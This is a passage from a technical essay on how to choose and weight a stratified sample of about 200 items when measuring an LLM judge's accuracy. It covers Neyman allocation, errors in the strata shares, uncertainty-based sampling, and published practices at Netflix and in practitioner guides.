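| Random (about 160, 30, 10) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Proportional (exactly 160, 30, 10) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Neyman (121, 63, 16) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
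| Equal thirds (67, 67, 66) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Equal precision (15, 119, 66) | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neyman allocation modestly improves overall precision, from 2.0 points to 1.6, and improves precision on boundary items more, from 8.7 points to 6.0. A random sample would need about 300 answers to match the overall precision and 420 to match it on boundary items.

About half of the gain comes from fixing the proportions. A random sample of 200 can easily contain 20 boundary items or 40, and its score rises or falls accordingly. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (2026), a study of search at Pinterest, describes fixing the proportions as removing the between-strata part of the variance. In the boiler example, that part is 17% of the total variance. Pinterest found stratified sampling of search queries impractical while people did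 the labelling, because each stratum needed many queries. A small team can manage three strata but not thirty.

### Mixes for other purposes

A team that wants equally precise estimates for every stratum should sample in proportion to p(1 − p) and ignore the shares. This allocation, shown in the last row of the table, has 119 boundary items and only 15 clear ones. The error is 4.4 points in every stratum, but the overall estimate is much worse than with a random sample. Equal thirds is a reasonable compromise if the team will report both stratum and overall estimates. It estimates edge cases twice as precisely as Neyman allocation and raises the overall error only from 1.6 to 1.9 points.

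To notice a change in the judge, the team can ignore the shares for another reason: it wants to know whether the judge has moved, whatever the effect on the workload's average. Suppose a new version of the judge is right on only 50% of boundary items instead of 65%, and nothing else changes. Overall accuracy falls by just over two points, which is less than the standard error of the difference between two random samples of 200. The 15-point fall on boundary items is 1.2 standard errors with 30 of them, 1.7 with 63 and 3.1 with 200. (These figures treat the two versions' results as independent. Rescoring the same items would usually make the errors smaller.)

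A set for noticing changes still needs some clear items, like the 12 clean and 12 flawed proposals among Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) also finds that the best design depends on the decision. It studies tests that, like Li's monitor, accumulate evidence through bets. Neyman allocation can assign low labelling probabilities to the prompts that most limit the size of the bet, so it isn't generally the best design for deciding on an update.

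A monitor also needs to test each stratum separately. Li simulated a mild drop in a product's quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, even when it sent 30% of items to the stronger of its two judges, while one that tested each topic separately detected it with the same budgets.

### What happens when the shares are wrong

The team uses the shares both to choose the mix and to weight the results, and mistakes in the weights matter far more. If it weights the results as 70% clear and 25% borderline when the true shares are 80% and 15%, its estimate will average 88.4%, which is 3.2 points too low, and collecting ten times as many labels wouldn't reduce that bias.

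If the team uses the same wrong guess only to choose the mix, it will label 93 clear items, 93 borderline items and 14 edge cases. Weighting those results by the true shares gives a standard error of 1.7 points, barely above the best possible 1.6. So a team can choose the mix by rough judgment, as long as it measures the true shares it uses as weights.

Measuring the shares of clear, borderline and edge-case items accurately takes a large sample. If the team estimates them by having people sort a separate random sample of 100 answers, the uncertainty in the shares raises the standard error of the overall estimate from 1.6 to 2.0 points, which eliminates the gain over a random sample of 200. Sorting 1,000 answers brings the error back to about 1.6, but if three people each read all 1,000 at a minute per answer, the work takes 50 hours in total.

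It is better to define the strata by something the team can compute for every answer in the workload, such as whether a panel of models disagrees about it. The team can then find each stratum's share by counting, with no sampling error. This also avoids the false advantage a judge gets when the same people both select and label the disputed items.

The answers on which models disagree only partly overlap with the ones people find borderline. Suppose the panel flags 15% of the workload, but only half of those answers are boundary items and half are clear. The missed boundary items stay in the "clear" stratum. The judge's accuracy is then 81% on the flagged answers and 94% in the "clear" stratum, a much smaller gap than 65% against 97%. Even with the best mix, the standard error for the whole workload is 1.9 points, almost the same as for a random sample.

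### Gains and losses in practice

Published gains are mostly smaller than in the idealised boiler example, where Neyman allocation lowers mean squared error (for an unbiased estimate, the square of the standard error) by 34%. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reported that, on a set of exam questions, this error was about 9% lower than random sampling's with equal or proportional allocation and 16% lower with approximate Neyman allocation. Kim found that letting sampling rates differ between two strata saved at most 12.9% of human reviews, and only when a model's ratings explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 10% in the other.

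Equal allocation can also make the estimate much less accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions into bands by the model's stated confidence. They simulated thousands of audits of 200 answers each. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each band, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true accuracies. Most answers fell into a few bands, so equal allocation put many of the labels in bands that hardly affected the total.

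Neyman allocation increases error most when a team misjudges which strata vary. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), using existing human ratings that included judgments of whether 19 question-answering systems had supported their answers with evidence. For each system, they sorted 1,000 answers into ten bins by an automatic score and used 250 human labels to estimate the share of supported answers. They based one set of quotas on how much the scores predicted the human labels would vary in each bin. Compared with proportional sampling of the same bins, these quotas lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and raised it for six, by up to 71.7%.

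In the worst case, the automatic scores implied that nearly every answer in the top bin was supported, so the rule cut that bin's quota from 25 labels to five. People found only 77% of those answers supported. For the system with the largest gain, the five lowest bins contained no variation, so moving labels out of them did no harm.

The same unequal quotas were also worse for choosing the best system. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling picked the true winner 99.1% of the time and the unequal quotas 97.2%. With 100 labels, proportional sampling picked the wrong winner 10.1% of the time and the unequal quotas 14.2%. A choice between two systems depends on the error in the difference between their scores, and some of that error cancels if both samples contain the same questions. A team comparing two judges should therefore test both on the same items, even if choosing items separately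 for each judge would estimate each one's accuracy slightly better.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend that teams without relevant older labels start with proportional sampling within score bins. This is sound advice when an automatic score is the only evidence about which bins vary. But when three strata differ as much as 97%, 65% and 85%, a team can safely sample the boundary stratum at two or three times its natural rate.

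### Sampling where the model is least sure

Some methods choose a labelling probability for each item. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès have a model predict every human label, then have people check low-confidence predictions more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each error by the item's chance of being checked, so an error on an item with a 5% chance counts twenty times. This applies Neyman's idea to single items and has the same weakness. If the model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, the item is unlikely to be checked but gets a very large weight if it is. Zrnic and Candès limit the problem by mixing their rule with a constant checking rate.

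Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the original code on the same post-election survey with different mixtures. Sampling at a constant rate, which ignores the model's uncertainty, gave slightly narrower intervals than an even mixture. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and simulated data, the constant rate gave comparable and often narrower intervals.

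In a further comparison, the uncertainty-driven rule and a rule that quickly settled on a constant rate gave intervals of similar width. Both did better than constant sampling with a model that never learned from the new labels, so most of the benefit probably came from retraining the model rather than from the choice of items.

Sfyraki and Wang also prove that, among rules that set the sampling rate for the current item using only past items, the best is to spend the budget at a constant rate. This is unsurprising, because such rules use no information about whether the current item is more worth sampling than the next. Li cites the paper as proving that uncertainty-driven sampling is no better than a fixed budget in the long run, but the theorem doesn't cover rules that use the current item, such as Zrnic and Candès's. The evidence against those rules comes from the experiments, where they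 didn't always help. A team with a fixed budget and no tested measure of uncertainty loses little by sampling at a constant rate within each stratum.

### Ratios in use

Netflix has published one of the more detailed designs. Its system writes short explanations of why it recommends a title, and a judge checks each one before members see it. If an explanation fails, the system revises it up to three times and drops it if it still fails. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 explanations, each rated by at least three people. The team stratifies the sample by the judge's decision (served without revision, served after revision, or dropped). It also favors newer titles, where it expects problems to appear first, and keeps the design the same from week to week.

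Stratifying by decision suits this system because the decision is known for every explanation, and each outcome can reveal a different mistake. The served explanations include any bad ones the judge passed, while the dropped ones include any good ones it rejected. Kong and colleagues don't report how the 300 were split among the three outcomes or give a calculation for the sample size. An even split would put 100 in each, enough to estimate any rate within an outcome with a standard error of at most about five percentage points. Because the sample is tilted toward new titles, its unweighted agreement rate doesn't describe the whole catalog.

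The judge is retuned if its score on the weekly sample falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The standard deviation comes from the raters' own scores against the majority label. Kong and colleagues expect this margin to widen when the week's items are harder, but it measures how much the raters' scores differ, not how hard the items are. If three raters are each in the minority on 10% of the items, all three score 90% and the margin is zero, even though they disagree on 30% of the items. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test, so it was never retuned.

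Netflix tuned the judge using a separate set of about 900 explanations, roughly 54% of which were failures. The set combined expert-written examples, borderline examples written by a model, and explanations from the real system. Kong and colleagues note that scores on this set don't measure defect rates in real traffic, where failures are far rarer.

Practitioners' guides mostly offer round numbers. Chrome for Developers suggests aligning a judge on 30 to 50 items, for example 10 passes and 20 failures, and using another 20 for a final test. It says that 30 to 50 items cover some edge cases but don't take long to label, and that extra failures give more opportunities to improve the rubric. It offers no calculation behind the numbers. The final test is too small to confirm much, because a judge with a true accuracy of 85% will score 75% or less on 20 items about one time in six.

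The hamel.dev guide recommends starting with around 30 examples and adding more until no new kinds of failure appear. A kind of failure that occurs in 5% of answers has about a 21% chance of not appearing in the first 30. The blogger Alpesh Nakrani makes 20% to 25% of a test set adversarial but admits that no number is universal. Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, suggests 15% adversarial cases and 40% to 60% of each label, then converting back to the real ratio. This conversion is the weighted estimate described above, with labels as the strata.

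Balanced labels are sensible for learning whether a judge can catch failures, but not for estimating how many answers pass. Choi, Kuai and colleagues derive the best balance for that second purpose, where a team uses the judge's two error rates to correct its pass rate. If a share θ of answers are good, and the judge passes a share s of the good ones and a share α of the bad ones, the best ratio of good to bad items is:

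θ√(s(1 − s)) : (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))

Suppose 95% of boiler answers are good, and the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The best test set is then about 91% good answers and 9% bad ones. But the team can't draw that mix directly, because it doesn't know which answers are bad until people label them.

Some studies deal with uneven samples by stating what their figures cover. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) took 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's scores, and states that its figures describe reliability on that sample, not average agreement on the raw output. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* reports its core sample separately from a challenge sample chosen for hard scoring cases. Reporting the two separately is the right choice when nobody knows the selection probabilities and weighting is impossible.

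### A procedure for 200 items

The team should first sort the whole workload into a few strata, using a rule it can apply automatically. For the boiler answers, the strata could be refusals and other unusual answers, answers on which a panel of models disagrees, and everything else. The panel shouldn't include the judge under test. Counting the answers in each stratum gives its share of the workload.

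The next step is a pilot of about ten random items from each stratum. People will often find gaps in the rubric during the pilot, and labels made before a rule changed no longer count as test results. The pilot is also used to estimate each stratum's standard deviation. If the judge is 97% accurate on clear items, it will make no mistakes on ten of them about 74% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and so would the stratum's quota. Choi, Kuai and colleagues avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to each stratum's results, so ten right out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

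If the rubric doesn't change, the team may be tempted to pool the pilot with the later labels. This can bias the estimate, because the pilot's results determined how many more labels each stratum received. Liu, Zou and colleagues found biases of up to 1.83 points and 95% intervals that contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Choi, Kuai and colleagues give an unbiased alternative:

Stratum accuracy = (correct pilot items + unsampled items × accuracy in the second sample) / all items in the stratum

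In a stratum of 1,500 answers, ten pilot items then count as only ten of the 1,500, so the pilot adds almost nothing to the estimate. Using 30 of the 200 labels for the pilot leaves 170, which give a standard error of 1.7 points with the best mix, compared with 1.8 for proportional sampling with all 200. The pilot therefore barely improves the precision of the overall figure. A team that has labels from an earlier round under the same rubric should use those to set the quotas instead of running a pilot.

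The team then applies Neyman's formula and raises any small quota to a minimum. Thirty items per stratum is a reasonable minimum, because even a perfect score on 30 is consistent with a true error rate of about 10%. In the boiler example, this changes the mix from 121, 63 and 16 to 112, 58 and 30. The overall standard error remains 1.6 points, and the standard error on edge cases falls from 8.9 to 6.5. If items in one stratum cost more to label, because they need, say, six ratings instead of three, the team should divide that stratum's WS by the square root of the cost per item.

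Before tuning the judge's prompt, the team should set aside part of the labelled items and save the current judge's scores on them, because items used for tuning can't give a fair test. For monitoring a pass-or-fail judge, about half of these items should be near the judge's pass mark, and most of the rest should be clearly good or clearly bad. No formula supports this exact split. If the judge gives numerical scores, the mix matters less, and as few as 20 items can reveal a large shift, as they did with the Brazilian essays.

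The report should give the number of items, the accuracy and an interval for each stratum, followed by the shares and the weighted total. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for documenting LLM judges, covers how the test set was created and whether it includes edge or hard cases. The shares should go beside that information so that readers can recalculate the total for a different workload. In the boiler example, the judge was right on 117 of 121 clear items, 41 of 63 boundary items and 14 of 16 edge cases. If boundary items grew from 15% to 25% of the answers and clear items fell from 80% to 70%, the weighted accuracy would fall from 91.5% to about 88%, as long as the judge's accuracy within each stratum stayed the same.
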